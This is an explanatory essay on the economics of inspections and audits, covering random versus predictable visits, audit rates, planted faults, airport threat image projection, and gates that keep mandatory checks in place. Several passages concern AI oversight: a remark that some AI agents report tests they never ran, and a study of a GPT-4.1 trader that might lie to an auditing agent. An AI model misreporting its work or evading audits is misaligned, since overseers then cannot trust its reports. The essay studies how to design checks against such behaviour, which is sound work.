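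A firm that knows the date can still cheat until just before the visit, so the scheme depends on violations being hard to undo. Suppose inspections are a year apart and shocks arrive once a year on average. A firm that makes no effort for the first 11 months has a 60% chance of falling out of compliance. To recover before the visit, it would need another shock in the last month, and the chance of that is only 8%. A predictable inspection doesn't deter violations that a firm can fix the night before, such as blocked fire exits, or violations that leave no trace, such as speeding.

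The firm must also have a lot to lose if the inspector ends the relationship, which is the harshest penalty available. Wagner and Knoepfle calculate the minimum loss needed for any scheme to work. With a discount rate of 5% a year, one shock a year, and a 90% chance that full effort preserves compliance, the loss must exceed 23 times the firm's yearly cost of effort. An airline that would lose its licence might meet that condition, but a contractor on a three-month job probably would not. The inspector must also care enough about future compliance to keep paying for visits even though it expects to find nothing.

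Fixed schedules also require more spending on inspections than a random rule would if the inspector could commit to it. When the inspector can't commit, Wagner and Knoepfle suggest getting the benefit of random inspections by separating the people who plan inspections from those who carry them out, and by publishing records that anyone can verify. If an outside body draws the names and publishes them, a skipped visit is as visible as a missed date on a fixed schedule.

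## Random audits: how often and how predictable

Random audits can deter agents from skipping a check, and they can also show how common faults are after routine checks have stopped. An audit rate that is high enough for one purpose may be far too low for the other. Both purposes require an auditor that keeps auditing even when it expects to find nothing, which takes commitment or a substitute for it.

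### Audits as a deterrent

Suppose an agent saves c = 1 each time it skips a required check. An auditor examines a share r of cases and imposes a penalty F for each skipped check it finds. As in the inspection game, the agent does better to check if

rF ≥ c.

With a penalty of 20, the audit rate must be at least 5%. The economist Gary Becker proposed this kind of reasoning about crime in 1968, and *The threat of regulatory environmental inspection* applies it to firms subject to environmental rules.

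The 5% audit rate doesn't depend on how rare faults are, provided the auditor can tell whether the agent made the check. Skipping is much harder to deter if the agent is penalized only when an audit finds a fault. At a base rate of 0.1%, a check that finds 80% of faults lowers the chance of a remaining fault by 0.08 percentage points. Even if audits found every remaining fault, the penalty would have to be 1/(0.05 × 0.0008), or 25,000.

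An auditor concerned about a rare fault should therefore look for skipped checks. Flight data from one randomly chosen trip would almost certainly have shown that the Bedford crew habitually skipped the control check. The auditor must use a record that the agent can't write itself, since some AI agents report tests they never ran.

The formula also leads to the standard argument for rare, severe penalties. An audit rate of 0.05% with a penalty of 2,000 gives the same average penalty as a rate of 5% with a penalty of 20, and it needs a hundredth of the audits. Audits take up people's time, while raising a fine takes almost none. In practice, people may be unable to pay a huge fine, and a mistaken one does great harm. A more basic weakness is that the argument assumes people respond to the average penalty.

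### Frequent small penalties or rare large ones?

*Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment* (Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues, 2021) reports four studies that tested this with 816 participants. According to Technion Canada's *On Violations, Enforcement, and Deterrence*, participants had many chances to earn more money by reporting a false result. At first nobody checked their answers. The researchers then said they would check a random sample and fine participants for each false answer they found. One group faced frequent inspections with small fines and the other faced rare inspections with large fines, so that the average penalty was the same.

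Frequent small fines reduced cheating more in every study. The difference was largest among people who had cheated most without enforcement, and it persisted when participants knew the size of the fine but not how often inspections would happen. It disappeared when the researchers compared policies with moderate inspection rates.

Their explanation is that people recall only a few past experiences, as in the naive sampler model. The model can show how much this might matter. Suppose skipping a check gains 1 and the average penalty is always 2, so that an agent who responds to averages would never skip. People see after each case whether there was an audit, and before the next one they recall between one and nine past cases. The model then predicts:

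| Audit rate | Penalty | How often people make the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 5% |
| 5% | 40 | 22% |
| 10% | 20 | 39% |
| 20% | 10 | 62% |
| 50% | 4 | 82% |

Each extra percentage point of auditing adds almost five points of compliance near the top of the table, but fewer than two at an audit rate of 20%. This agrees with Technion Canada's report that where enforcement reaches fewer than 10% of violations, raising it by a few points can cut violations drastically. The model predicts that the advantage of frequent audits shrinks at moderate rates, though not that it vanishes. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* notes that people who choose from experience consistently give too little weight to events with less than a 20% chance.

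People who choose once, from a written description, make the opposite mistake. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* cites a study in which 83% of participants preferred a certain loss of 5 to a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000, although the average loss is the same. Such results make rare, severe penalties look more effective than they are for everyday rules. A large penalty may still work well when someone makes a decision once and can see the penalty, but a daily check is much more like the repeated choices that Teodorescu and colleagues studied.

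Evidence from outside the laboratory mostly agrees. Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, followed more than a million cars through several years of speed camera records. After drivers received a ticket, their speeding rate fell by a third and repeat offences fell by 70%. Higher fines had a limited additional effect. *Regulation enforcement*, which uses data on mines from 2004 to 2009, found no improvement in safety when penalties rose but inspection rates stayed the same. Accidents fell significantly once inspections also increased. Because penalties were already higher by then, the study doesn't show that more inspections would have worked under the old penalties.

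An inspector can respond to only so many violations, which limits frequent enforcement. *Continuous punishment and potential gentle rule enforcement* examines trying to punish every visible violation mildly. If people are rational, this can eliminate violations even when the enforcer has few resources, because the enforcer can punish every offender as long as there are few of them. In simulations of people who learn from experience, the result depends on the chance of detection and the enforcer's resources. It may therefore be easier to keep a habit of checking than to restore one that most people have dropped.

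Some people respond to neither experience nor information. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation*, had 267 people play a game in which clicking on one of two planets could lose them points. Some learned from experience to avoid that planet, and others avoided it only after the researchers explained which one caused the losses. A third group kept clicking on it even after the explanation.

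### Illegal fish and predictable inspectors

Nobody in the laboratory could hide a false answer from an inspection, but fish vendors in Chile had more ways to evade one. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces. For *Slippery Fish* (2022), Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak worked with the national fisheries service on a randomised trial during the 2015 ban. The trial covered 106 circuits, which are groups of vendors who move together between street markets on set days of the week.

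The service sent inspectors to 83 of the circuits. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. The researchers randomly assigned each of these circuits to visits on a fixed schedule or on changing days, and to visits once a week or more often, usually twice. They also sent trained surveyors posing as shoppers to try to buy hake, including fish not on display.

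Hake became harder to buy everywhere during the month. The table shows how much further the share of stalls selling it fell in inspected circuits than in uninspected ones:

| Type of inspection | Extra fall in stalls selling hake |
|---|---|
| Unpredictable days | 19.2 points |
| Predictable days | 6.0 points |
| Once a week | 16.2 points |
| More than once a week | 7.0 points |

The advantage of unpredictable visits is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.036). Vendors inspected on a fixed schedule seem to have moved their illegal sales to markets and days without inspections, and some closed their stalls where they expected a visit. The evidence for these responses is weaker because the fisheries service chose which market to inspect in each circuit, rather than picking one at random.

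The fixed schedule unsurprisingly failed here, since a vendor can keep hake off the stall for one morning. Predictable inspections can work when a violation is slow to undo. Unpredictable visits were harder to run because inspectors had to be on call for longer.

The result on frequency is more surprising but much less certain. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak think frequent visits taught vendors how to avoid fines. Some vendors hid the hake in a cooler behind the stall. Others put it on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August. Inspectors tended to accept this claim, even though the ban also covered frozen hake. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas used one of these tricks, and after four visits almost all of them did.

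In their model, a vendor's expected fine is

chance of a visit × chance that a visit leads to a fine × size of the fine.

With each visit, the vendor comes to expect more visits but also learns what inspectors overlook. The researchers simulated vendors who received a visit in 50% or 30% of periods. The higher rate reduced sales faster at first, but did worse than the lower rate between about the 12th and 24th periods. It then did better again because vendors could never make their tricks completely reliable. The real trial lasted only a month, too short to show whether frequent inspections would eventually have worked better.

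The difference between weekly and more frequent visits could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). In a research brief from the same year, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak nevertheless conclude that random audits "conducted at low frequency" deter more effectively. The trial supports random audits, but testing whether low frequency makes them more effective would require a larger or longer trial.

Even if the frequency result is real, it doesn't contradict the laboratory studies. Teodorescu and colleagues fined participants every time they verified a false answer, so more inspections meant more fines. In Chile, more inspections may have made each one less likely to lead to a fine. Suppose the penalty is 20 and an auditor doubles the audit rate from 5% to 10%. If every audit exposes a skipped check, the average penalty per skipped check rises from 1 to 2. If the agent learns to fool 60% of all audits,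 the average penalty falls to 0.8, and skipping a check is worthwhile if it saves the agent 1.

Audits should therefore be frequent enough for people to remember them, but hard to learn to evade. The auditor can vary the day, the inspector and what the inspector examines, and can publish how many skipped checks it found without explaining how it found them. The mystery shoppers were harder to evade than the inspectors because a vendor who hid hake from a mystery shopper would also have hidden it from customers.

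In some areas the fisheries service also sent letters, flyers and posters asking consumers not to buy hake in September. This campaign reduced sales about as much as inspections did, and vendors who faced only the campaign did not start hiding or freezing fish.

### Audits as a measurement

Random audits cannot deter faults that arise by chance, such as a bad batch of parts or a software update that makes an AI system less reliable, but they do provide evidence of how often such faults occur.

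Suppose the base rate was low enough to justify dropping the routine check, and it has now jumped to 5% without anyone noticing. The auditor examines 2% of cases, and each audit finds 80% of the faults present. The chance that a given case leads to a detected fault is

0.02 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.0008,

so the first detection takes 1,250 cases on average. By then about 61 faults have escaped.

An audit catches any given fault with probability rd, here 1.6%, so on average 1/(rd) − 1 faults escape before the first detection, whatever the base rate. If the base rate had jumped to 0.5% instead, detection would take 12,500 cases on average, but about 61 faults would still escape. Keeping the average number of escapes below ten would require an audit rate above 11%.

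The best rate balances these losses against the cost of auditing. In the first worked example, a check costs 1 and saves 10 on average when the base rate is 5%, so each unchecked case loses 9. Over 1,250 cases, the delay loses 11,250. Doubling the audit rate halves this loss, so at a general rate r it is 225/r. If h is the chance per case of such a jump, the average cost per case is

r + 225h/r,

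which is lowest when r = √(225h). If a jump happens once in a million cases, the best audit rate is 1.5%. If it happens once in 10,000 cases, the best rate is 15%. Most organisations don't know h, but the square root makes the answer forgiving, since a fourfold error in h changes the best rate only twofold.

An auditor has to choose cases at random for the results to represent all cases. Suppose 5% of cases look suspicious, and 10% of those are faulty, compared with 0.2% of the unsuspicious cases. The overall fault rate is 0.69%. If the rate among unsuspicious cases rises to 1%, the overall rate more than doubles to 1.45%, but an auditor who examines only suspicious cases will see no change.

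Tax authorities face this problem because most of their audits target returns that look wrong. Targeting recovers more tax per audit but reveals little about evasion among everyone else. The US Internal Revenue Service therefore also audits a random sample of returns under its National Research Program. It uses the results to estimate how much tax people fail to report and to improve how it selects returns for ordinary audits. Since auditors miss some hidden income, it adjusts the estimate upwards, in effect allowing for a detection rate d below 1.

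Random audits can sample some cases at a higher rate than others. An auditor could examine 20% of suspicious cases and 1% of the rest. Each fault found would then represent about five faults in the suspicious group or 100 in the other. This concentrates audits where faults are likely while still allowing the auditor to estimate the base rate. The estimate may be rough, though. Even with 1,000 audits at a uniform rate, finding ten faults is consistent with a base rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

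### Rules that cut inspection and restore it

An auditor also needs a rule for what to do when an audit finds a fault. Harold Dodge, a quality engineer at Bell Laboratories, published one for continuous production in 1943. The inspector checks every item until a set number in a row are clean, then checks only a random fraction. As soon as a sampled item is faulty, the inspector returns to checking every item and restarts the count.

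Suppose the inspector requires 600 clean checks in a row and then samples 2% of cases, with the same costs and 80% detection rate as before. If i is the required run and f the sampling fraction, the long-run share of cases checked is

f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − pd)ⁱ).

For a steady base rate, this gives:

| Base rate | Share of cases checked | Average cost: Dodge's rule | Average cost: never check | Average cost: always check |
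|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.29 | 0.26 | 1.06 |
| 0.5% | 18% | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 1% | 72% | 1.88 | 2.60 | 1.60 |
| 2% | 99.7% | 2.21 | 5.20 | 2.20 |

At both ends of the table, the rule performs nearly as well as the better of the two fixed policies, without requiring the inspector to estimate the base rate. It does worst near 1%, where long clean runs are still fairly common but checking everything would be better.

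Dodge's rule restarts the count after each fault, so the inspector will eventually get a full clean run by chance even when faults are common, but continued sampling limits the damage. At a base rate of 2%, the inspector needs about a million checks on average to get 600 clean results in a row, and the sample then finds a fault and restores full checking after only about 3,100 cases. At 0.1%, a fault in the sample triggers about 770 unnecessary checks, but this happens only once in 62,500 cases.

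Dodge later applied the same idea to whole deliveries, a method called skip-lot sampling. After enough deliveries in a row have passed, the factory inspects only some of the later ones, and it goes back to inspecting every delivery when one fails. This suits a supplier with steady quality better than a strategic one, which, if it knows the rule, can earn a lower inspection rate with good parts and then send worse ones. But if the supplier has to pay for the restored inspections, each failure found means paying for at least 600 checks, so the rule also deters the supplier from doing this.

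### Spot-checks of AI agents' claims

AI agents increasingly give each other reasons for their proposals, and a receiving agent could verify a random sample of those reasons. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, tested this with two copies of GPT-4.1 acting as a trader and a risk manager in a simulated financial firm. The trader proposed a transaction with up to four claims that a program could verify, such as that the risk was within the firm's limit. The manager then approved or rejected it. In the main comparison, the manager audited 30% of proposals and verified one, two or all four claims.

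When the manager verified one random claim, 0.6% of the approved proposals broke the firm's limits, compared with 1.0% when it verified all four. Bańka and Chudziak take this as a sign that the prospect of a small random check strongly deters the trader from lying about anything.

The evidence for deterrence is weak. Bad approvals were also below 1% without audits, so the audits had almost nothing to prevent. The incentives don't support deterrence either. In the paper's model, a trader gains V from getting a bad proposal approved and loses L if an audit exposes it. Apart from small differences in writing costs, lying is unattractive only if the chance of detection is at least V/(V + L). With a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, that threshold is one in three, but audits of 30% of proposals can't detect more than 30% of lies. With a gain of 2 and a loss of 1, the threshold is two in three, yet only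 0.4% of approved proposals were bad. Something other than the average penalty must have kept the trader from exploiting the audits, such as the model's training or the wording of its instructions.

The single-claim audits may also have been too weak to find much. They never failed a proposal, while 26% of the four-claim audits did. If a proposal has at least one false claim, a claim picked at random will be false at least a quarter of the time. Single-claim audits should therefore have failed at least 6% of proposals if the trader behaved the same way under both kinds of audit and each claim could be tested alone. Perhaps some errors show up only when the manager compares two claims.

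The clearest benefit came from stating claims in a form that a program could verify. The manager approved more than 96% of borderline but acceptable proposals when they included such claims, and at most about 9% when they didn't. Each exchange in this experiment stood alone, so the trader couldn't learn from earlier audits. To test deterrence, researchers would need a trader that can do so and that lies often when there are no audits.

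Spot-checks may be more useful for measuring what AI agents do. Coding agents tend to follow a given instruction either every time or never, so a few audits per instruction would find most of the ones they ignore. This is much easier than estimating how often a rare fault occurs.

### When one escaped fault is too many

Random audits are poor at finding a rare fault before it does catastrophic harm. If 2% of cases are audited and each audit has an 80% chance of detecting a fault, the first fault has a 98.4% chance of escaping. If faults occur once in a million cases, the first detection takes 62.5 million cases on average, and disasters will almost certainly expose the problem before an audit does. Even if every audit were perfect, it would take about three million clean audits, or 150 million cases at the 2% rate, to be confident that the fault rate was below one in a million.

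Audits are more useful if catastrophic faults have the same causes as common, milder ones. Suppose a deteriorating process produces 1,000 mild faults for each catastrophic one. About 61 faults still escape before an audit finds one, but the chance that any of them is catastrophic is only about 6%. A factory can therefore learn from mild faults that its process has gone wrong, usually before a catastrophic one escapes. Audits give no such warning of a catastrophic fault with a separate cause, such as a rare combination of settings that produces no mild faults.

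For those faults, random audits can still keep people making the check that would find them, because an auditor can observe a skipped check on an ordinary day, when there is no fault to find. But audits never deter every skipped check. If they persuade a crew to check the controls before 95% of takeoffs, and a gust lock is left on by chance, there is still a one-in-twenty risk that the crew didn't look.

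## Changing what a check costs and what it returns

Audits deter an agent from skipping checks by making it risky to skip them. An organisation can also make checking more attractive by making it easier, paying the agent to do it or giving the agent more errors to find. The agent then gains by checking even when nobody audits.

### Cheaper checks

By the break-even rule, halving the cost of a check halves the base rate at which an agent stops. In the first worked example, a check costs 1 and stops being worthwhile below 0.5%. To keep it worthwhile at 0.1%, somebody has to cut its cost to 0.2, and if faults then become ten times rarer, to 0.02. As long as a check costs anything, some base rate is too low to justify it. (An entropy cost already falls as faults become rarer, so it needs less cutting.)

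*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI programming tools, describes a study in which Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious.

A tool can also reduce reviewers' work by showing them what they don't need to check. In *The Checking Problem* (2026), which examines AI tools for regulated firms, reviewers had to check everything from a tool that gave no sign of its confidence. When the tool had to cite sources and state its confidence, the share they had to check fell to 49%, and errors stayed within tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool also verify its own work lowered the share only to 44%, took 2.3 times as long and pushed errors above the tolerance. Reducing checks this way does little to catch rare faults, because reviewers skip the output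 that the tool marks as confident, including any mistakes in it.

Making checks easier may also fail to change a group's habits. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who are influenced by what others do. Easier verification did not reduce the simulation's measure of harm from overreliance, but making verification highly visible led almost everyone to verify. The simulation has not yet been fitted to real data.

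*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* sets the standard that verification "must be cheaper than uncritical acceptance". Reducing the effort of checking cannot meet that standard by itself, because accepting something unchecked takes no effort. But an organisation can ensure that skipping the check saves nothing.

### Checks that are already paid for

Suppose a company reserves an hour of each reviewer's day for checking, and the reviewer has to spend that hour at the checking desk whether or not any checking happens. The hour is a sunk check cost. If k is the reserved cost per case and e is any extra cost of actually making the check, then

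cost without a check = k + pL

cost with a check = k + e + p[ds + (1 − d)L].

The k cancels out, which leaves a break-even rate of

p* = e / (d(L − s)).

If e is zero, p* is also zero, and the agent does better to check no matter how rare faults are. This holds even if the agent underestimates the base rate or bears only a tenth of the loss, as long as it thinks faults are possible and bears some of the loss. The agent also keeps collecting evidence, so a lucky run of clean checks cannot permanently stop it from checking.

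For e to be zero, the agent must have no other use for the reserved resource. If the reviewer can answer email during the hour and values that at 0.5 per skipped check, p* is 0.25%. Computing time reserved for tests is sunk only if an AI agent can't use it for its main task.

The check must also need no further effort, and a person paid in advance to watch a screen still has to concentrate. False alarms count toward e as well. If a check wrongly stops one case in 1,000 and each false alarm costs 10, then e is 0.01 and the check stops being worthwhile when fewer than one case in 20,000 is faulty. Paying in advance therefore works better for automated tests with few false alarms than for human review.

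Reserving the resource doesn't reduce what the organisation spends on checking. At a base rate of 0.1%, it still spends 1 per case to avert an expected loss of 0.2. That may be sensible if the true loss is larger than the agent's share, or if the base rate could rise unnoticed. But whoever sets the budget has to renew it each year, even after years of clean results, and is tempted to end the checks at each renewal rather than in every case.

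The reserved budget must also expire. Organisations usually try to avoid this, because people tend to waste money they would otherwise lose. Siemroth (2023), in *Ending Wasteful Year-End Spending*, cites research showing that letting people carry unused funds into the next year can reduce this waste, and finds that carrying over only part can work even better. With a checking budget, however, carry-over gives the agent a reason to skip a check now, because it can save that check for later.

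*Optimal Sequential Assignment with Capacity Constrained Verification* (2026) shows this in a model where someone assigns positions to a series of applicants and has a limited number of free verifications. When more positions than verifications remain, the best policy can be to accept an applicant unchecked and save the verification for a later one.

### When free checks run short

Reserved capacity often covers only some of the cases. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) models an authority that hands out something valuable, such as pollution permits. Each applicant wants as much as possible, and only the applicant knows how much the authority would ideally give them. The authority can audit up to k applicants at no extra cost, but no more. Brzustowski and Erlanson think this fits a public agency with a fixed number of auditors on the payroll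 and too little time to hire others.

The best policy sets a cutoff. Anyone who asks for less receives the cutoff amount without an audit, and anyone who asks for more may be audited at random. An audited applicant who told the truth receives the full amount, and one who lied receives nothing. Applicants who ask for more but aren't audited receive less than they asked for, so an honest applicant is glad to be audited.

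An authority can leave even a free audit unused, because auditing a small request brings no benefit. In an example with two applicants and one audit, the cutoff is 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the authority audits neither applicant about 3% of the time.

If the number of applicants grows and the authority can still audit only the same share of them, this limit acts like a price for each audit. Auditing one applicant means not auditing another, so the authority skips some applicants even though auditing them would bring a small benefit.

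Weighing each check against the one it displaces can keep checks in place when faults become rare. Suppose an inspector has time to check 100 of 1,000 cases and picks those most likely to be faulty. If every kind of fault becomes ten times rarer, each check is worth a tenth as much, but so is the check it displaces, so the inspector still makes 100 checks. With a fixed penalty of 1 per check, the inspector could have stopped checking altogether.

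### Paying for checks

An organisation can pay a bonus b for each check or a reward R for each fault found. The break-even rates are then

p* = (c − b) / (d(L − s)) with a bonus for checking

p* = c / (d(L − s + R)) with a reward for finding faults.

At a base rate of 0.1%, a check in the worked example returns 0.2 and costs 1. Either a bonus of 0.8 per check or a reward of 1,000 for each fault found would make the check break even. Both cost the organisation the same on average, because only one check in 1,250 finds a fault. If faults become ten times rarer, the bonus has to rise to only 0.98, but the reward has to rise to 12,250.

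People also respond much more to a small gain they receive often, as Roth and colleagues found in Study 4 of their checking experiments. They gave 40 participants a choice between a safe option worth 0, a gamble that gained 10 points one time in ten and otherwise lost 1, and a check that revealed which of the two was better. The check cost 0.2 points in three quarters of trials and 1.4 in the rest. After 100 trials, the participants played another 100 with the cost cut to a fifth, and 100 with the original cost and a bonus of 0.4 points for checking. Typically, half the group got the lower cost first and the other half got the bonus first.

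| Version | Average payoff from checking | Trials in which checking paid best | Checking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cost | 0.5 | 0% | 17.7% |
| Cost cut to a fifth | 0.9 | 0% | 27.3% |
| Bonus for checking | 0.9 | 75% | 60% |

The lower cost and the bonus were worth the same on average, but the bonus increased checking about four times as much. However low the cost, checking always paid slightly less than the gamble when the gamble won, and slightly less than the safe option when it didn't. With the bonus, checking came out 0.2 ahead in three trials out of four. People who rely on a few remembered trials therefore mostly remember checking as the better choice when there was a bonus and as a worse choice when there wasn't.

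A version of the naive sampler model predicted checking rates of 32%, 37% and 58%, which was close for the bonus but too high for the other two versions. The experiment is limited because everyone started with the most expensive check. On the first trial, 73% of participants checked, but fewer than half checked on the first trial of the next version. A lower cost might work better on people who have not already given up checking.

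In the fault example, a bonus of 0.8 would be enough for an agent that calculates averages, as Lijo's AI reviewer did. It would hardly affect a person who relies on small samples, because a check would still lose 0.2 in almost every case. With a bonus slightly above 1, a check that finds no fault would bring a small gain, and the same person would check nearly every time.

### The trouble with rewarding the act

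A bonus for checking rewards careless checks too, as does paying a manager a fee per audit. It can also encourage checks that aren't worth making. In Studies 2 and 3, people checked too much when checking usually gave a better result than not checking. Roth and colleagues suggest that doctors may order unnecessary scans for a similar reason, because a scan usually finds no tumour and the patient is happy to hear it.

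In Agarwal and colleagues' inspection game, an auditor facing a side that always complies will keep checking everything only if the cost of an audit plus the penalty for auditing a sound answer is zero or less. The designer therefore has to make audits of sound answers free or profitable for the auditor, which removes the auditor's reason to be selective. Huang and colleagues find that changing workers' incentives can leave an institution better or worse off.

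Paying a checker for results is difficult when only the checker knows them. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) studies how to motivate someone whose observations are private and take effort to make. Rahman's 2010 working paper gives the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to compare the cash in the till with each night's bills. Whether Ann pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch or for reporting none, Bob can make that report without counting. With a flat wage, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to count.

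In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't, so he has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

### How planted faults change the calculation

The money missing from Ann's till is a planted fault, one that someone inserts on purpose to see whether the checker finds it. Planted faults let an organisation pay checkers for finding faults even when real ones almost never occur.

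Suppose the organisation plants faults in a share g of cases and pays r for each one found. Ignoring the few cases with both kinds of fault, a check pays when

d[p(L − s) + gr] > c.

Real faults in 0.1% of cases contribute 0.2, as before. Planted faults in 5% of cases, with a reward of 20, contribute 0.8 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.8. The total equals the cost of 1, so the agent breaks even. If the organisation raises the planting rate above 6.25%, planted faults alone return more than the check costs, and the agent gains by checking however rare real faults become.

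The rewards are simply transferred to the checker, but checking uses up effort. Planting faults makes sense only if the organisation has a reason to want a check that the agent would be right to drop based on its own figures, for example because the loss from a missed fault would fall mostly on others.

Many small rewards should again work better on people than a few large ones. The naive sampler model predicts that a person would check about 18% of the time if 5% of cases contained planted errors, with a reward of 20 for each one found. Planting errors in 10% of cases with a reward of 10 would keep the average reward the same but raise the checking rate to about 33%.

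Rahman works out the payments in a second example, in which a supervisor can observe a worker at a cost of 1. The owner usually tells the worker to work but sometimes secretly tells the worker to shirk. If the owner asks for shirking on 5% of days, the supervisor gets 1/0.95, or about 1.05, for correctly reporting work and 1/0.05, or 20, for correctly reporting shirking. A supervisor who never looks and always gives the same answer earns 1 on average. A supervisor who looks earns 2 on average but spends 1 on looking, so slightly higher payments make looking the better choice.

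The owner loses the work that the worker would have done on those days. Ordering shirking on 1% of days reduces the loss but raises the payment for reporting it to 100. The owner can never stop ordering it, because a supervisor who knows that the worker always works has no reason to look. The scheme also fails if the worker tells the supervisor about the secret order. Rahman points to similar tests, including one in which New York police investigators left wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand them in.

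### Fake bombs in airport X-rays

Airports use planted faults on a large scale. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that it was planted, and the screener inspects the bag again without it. The idea is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales's *One Year Later* traces it to a 1964 discussion by Broadbent of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

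In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted threat images shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years. The software added these images to 2.9% of bags. They compared the screeners' scores on these images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security.

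Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher at finding plants had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item in a covert test. But the plants were easier to find, so a screener who finds 90% of them probably finds a smaller share of real threats. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests.

Scoring a screener fairly takes many plants. In the first half-year, 93 plants per screener were enough for a rough comparison, but decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, required 159. By the last half-year, screeners were finding most plants and differed less from one another, so those decisions required 324. About 82% of screeners saw fewer than that. The shortfall matters because the European Union requires extra training for screeners with low scores, and some airports base rewards or penalties on the scores.

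The airport data show that plants can measure how well people search, but not that plants make people search better, because the study had no comparison group working without plants. Screeners' detection of plants improved over the four years, perhaps because they became more skilled or had seen the pictures before. The laboratory probe-trial experiment by Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues is better evidence that extra targets reduce the low-prevalence effect.

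### Plants that look like plants

If checkers can recognise planted faults, they can collect the reward without looking for real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested this with 83 screeners and 600 airport images in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. About one in six planted items looked artificial. Some appeared to pass through solid objects, which made no measurable difference to detection. Others lay at an odd angle to the rest of the image, which made them easier to find.

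The effect was small. The researchers estimate that without the odd angles, screeners at that airport would have missed 12.8% of plants instead of 11.7%. Visible flaws affected about 7% of plants in bags but 45% of those among loose items in a tray, so airports could avoid many of these flaws by choosing moderately cluttered bags. The study did not test whether screeners remember particular pictures. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, staff replaced at least 10% of the pictures each year.

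Planted errors can also differ in kind from real ones. When Lijo's AI reviewer could look up some or all of the figures, it corrected 89% of the planted figures that were taken from another company. These left a duplicate figure in the brief, which could give the error away. For the other kinds of error, the reviewer corrected between 44% and 67%.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A test without omissions would not have revealed that weakness, and a checker rewarded for finding planted errors has little reason to look for kinds of error that nobody plants. Such a reward also encourages false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

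### Plants that escape and records that mislead

A planted fault that the checker misses can do harm if it goes into use. With planted faults in 5% of cases and a detection rate of 80%, the checker misses a planted fault in 1% of cases and a real one in 0.02%. If the organisation forgets to remove one in 50 of the missed planted faults, it doubles the number of faults that escape.

Airports avoid this danger because the fake bomb exists only on the screen. A false invoice or a bug in a program can cause real damage, so the organisation must keep a complete list of the errors it plants and remove them before anyone uses the work. It could also plant them in copies that never go into use, provided the checker can't tell which cases are copies.

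Planted faults also distort the checker's estimate of the base rate. In the example, 5.1% of cases contain a fault, planted or real, but only 0.1% contain a real one. The higher rate may help a person who tends to miss rare targets, but it misleads an agent that uses its record to decide how long to look. In the search model's example, a calibrated checker would not check at all at the real rate of 0.1%. A checker that counted planted faults as real would spend nine minutes on each case and avert a loss of only half a minute.

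Telling checkers which finds were plants corrects the record but creates another risk. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe after the system indicates that it contains no plant. They will almost always be right because real bombs are so rare, but the suspicious object could still be one. At the airport they studied, such bags went on to a manual search or a test for explosives. They also recommend frequent covert tests, which use a real object in a bag, so no signal on the screen identifies it as a test.

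An organisation that records planted and real faults separately can use the planted ones to estimate how many real faults its checkers miss. Suppose a checker examines 10,000 cases and finds 400 of 500 planted faults and eight real ones. If the checker finds real faults at the same 80% rate, there were probably about ten and the checker missed two. But if real faults are harder to find and the checker catches only half of them, there were about 16 and the checker missed eight.

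## Mandatory checks that learning cannot remove

Bonuses and planted faults give an agent a reason to check, but the agent can still skip the check. A mandatory check removes that choice because the action cannot go ahead until the check is complete.

A written rule doesn't achieve this by itself. The company that operated the Bedford jet required its pilots to complete every checklist and warned that they could lose their jobs if they ignored procedures. But the NTSB points out that the company had no way of noticing when they did. Airline crews also deliberately departed from a procedure at least once on 49% of the more than 20,000 flights in a safety audit programme between 1996 and 2013.

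Learning can remove a required check in three ways. An agent may stop choosing it, as the Bedford pilots did. The memory or instructions that call for the check may change, so that the agent no longer has the rule. Or the agent may keep performing the check without putting any effort into it, like a reviewer who approves reports unread. Each needs a different defence:

| How the check disappears | What keeps it in place |
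|---|---|
| The agent stops choosing it | A gate outside the agent blocks the action until the check has passed |
| The agent's memory or instructions lose it | The rule sits where the agent cannot edit it, and someone else controls changes |
| The agent goes through the motions | A program does the check, or audits and planted faults test the checker's work |

### Gates outside the agent

A gate blocks an action until a check has passed, and the agent cannot change the gate. For example, a code repository can reject any change that fails its tests, and a bank can hold a large payment until a second person approves it.

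A gate also takes away much of the incentive to skip. Let V be what a policy (a rule for choosing actions) earns before the cost of checks, k the cost of passing the gate once, and n the number of times the agent passes it. The total earnings J of any two policies A and B are

J(A) = V(A) − nk and J(B) = V(B) − nk,

so J(A) − J(B) = V(A) − V(B).

A mandatory check reduces every policy's reward by the same amount, k, so it doesn't change which policy gets more reward. Training favours the policy with more reward, so it creates no pressure against the check, however large k is.

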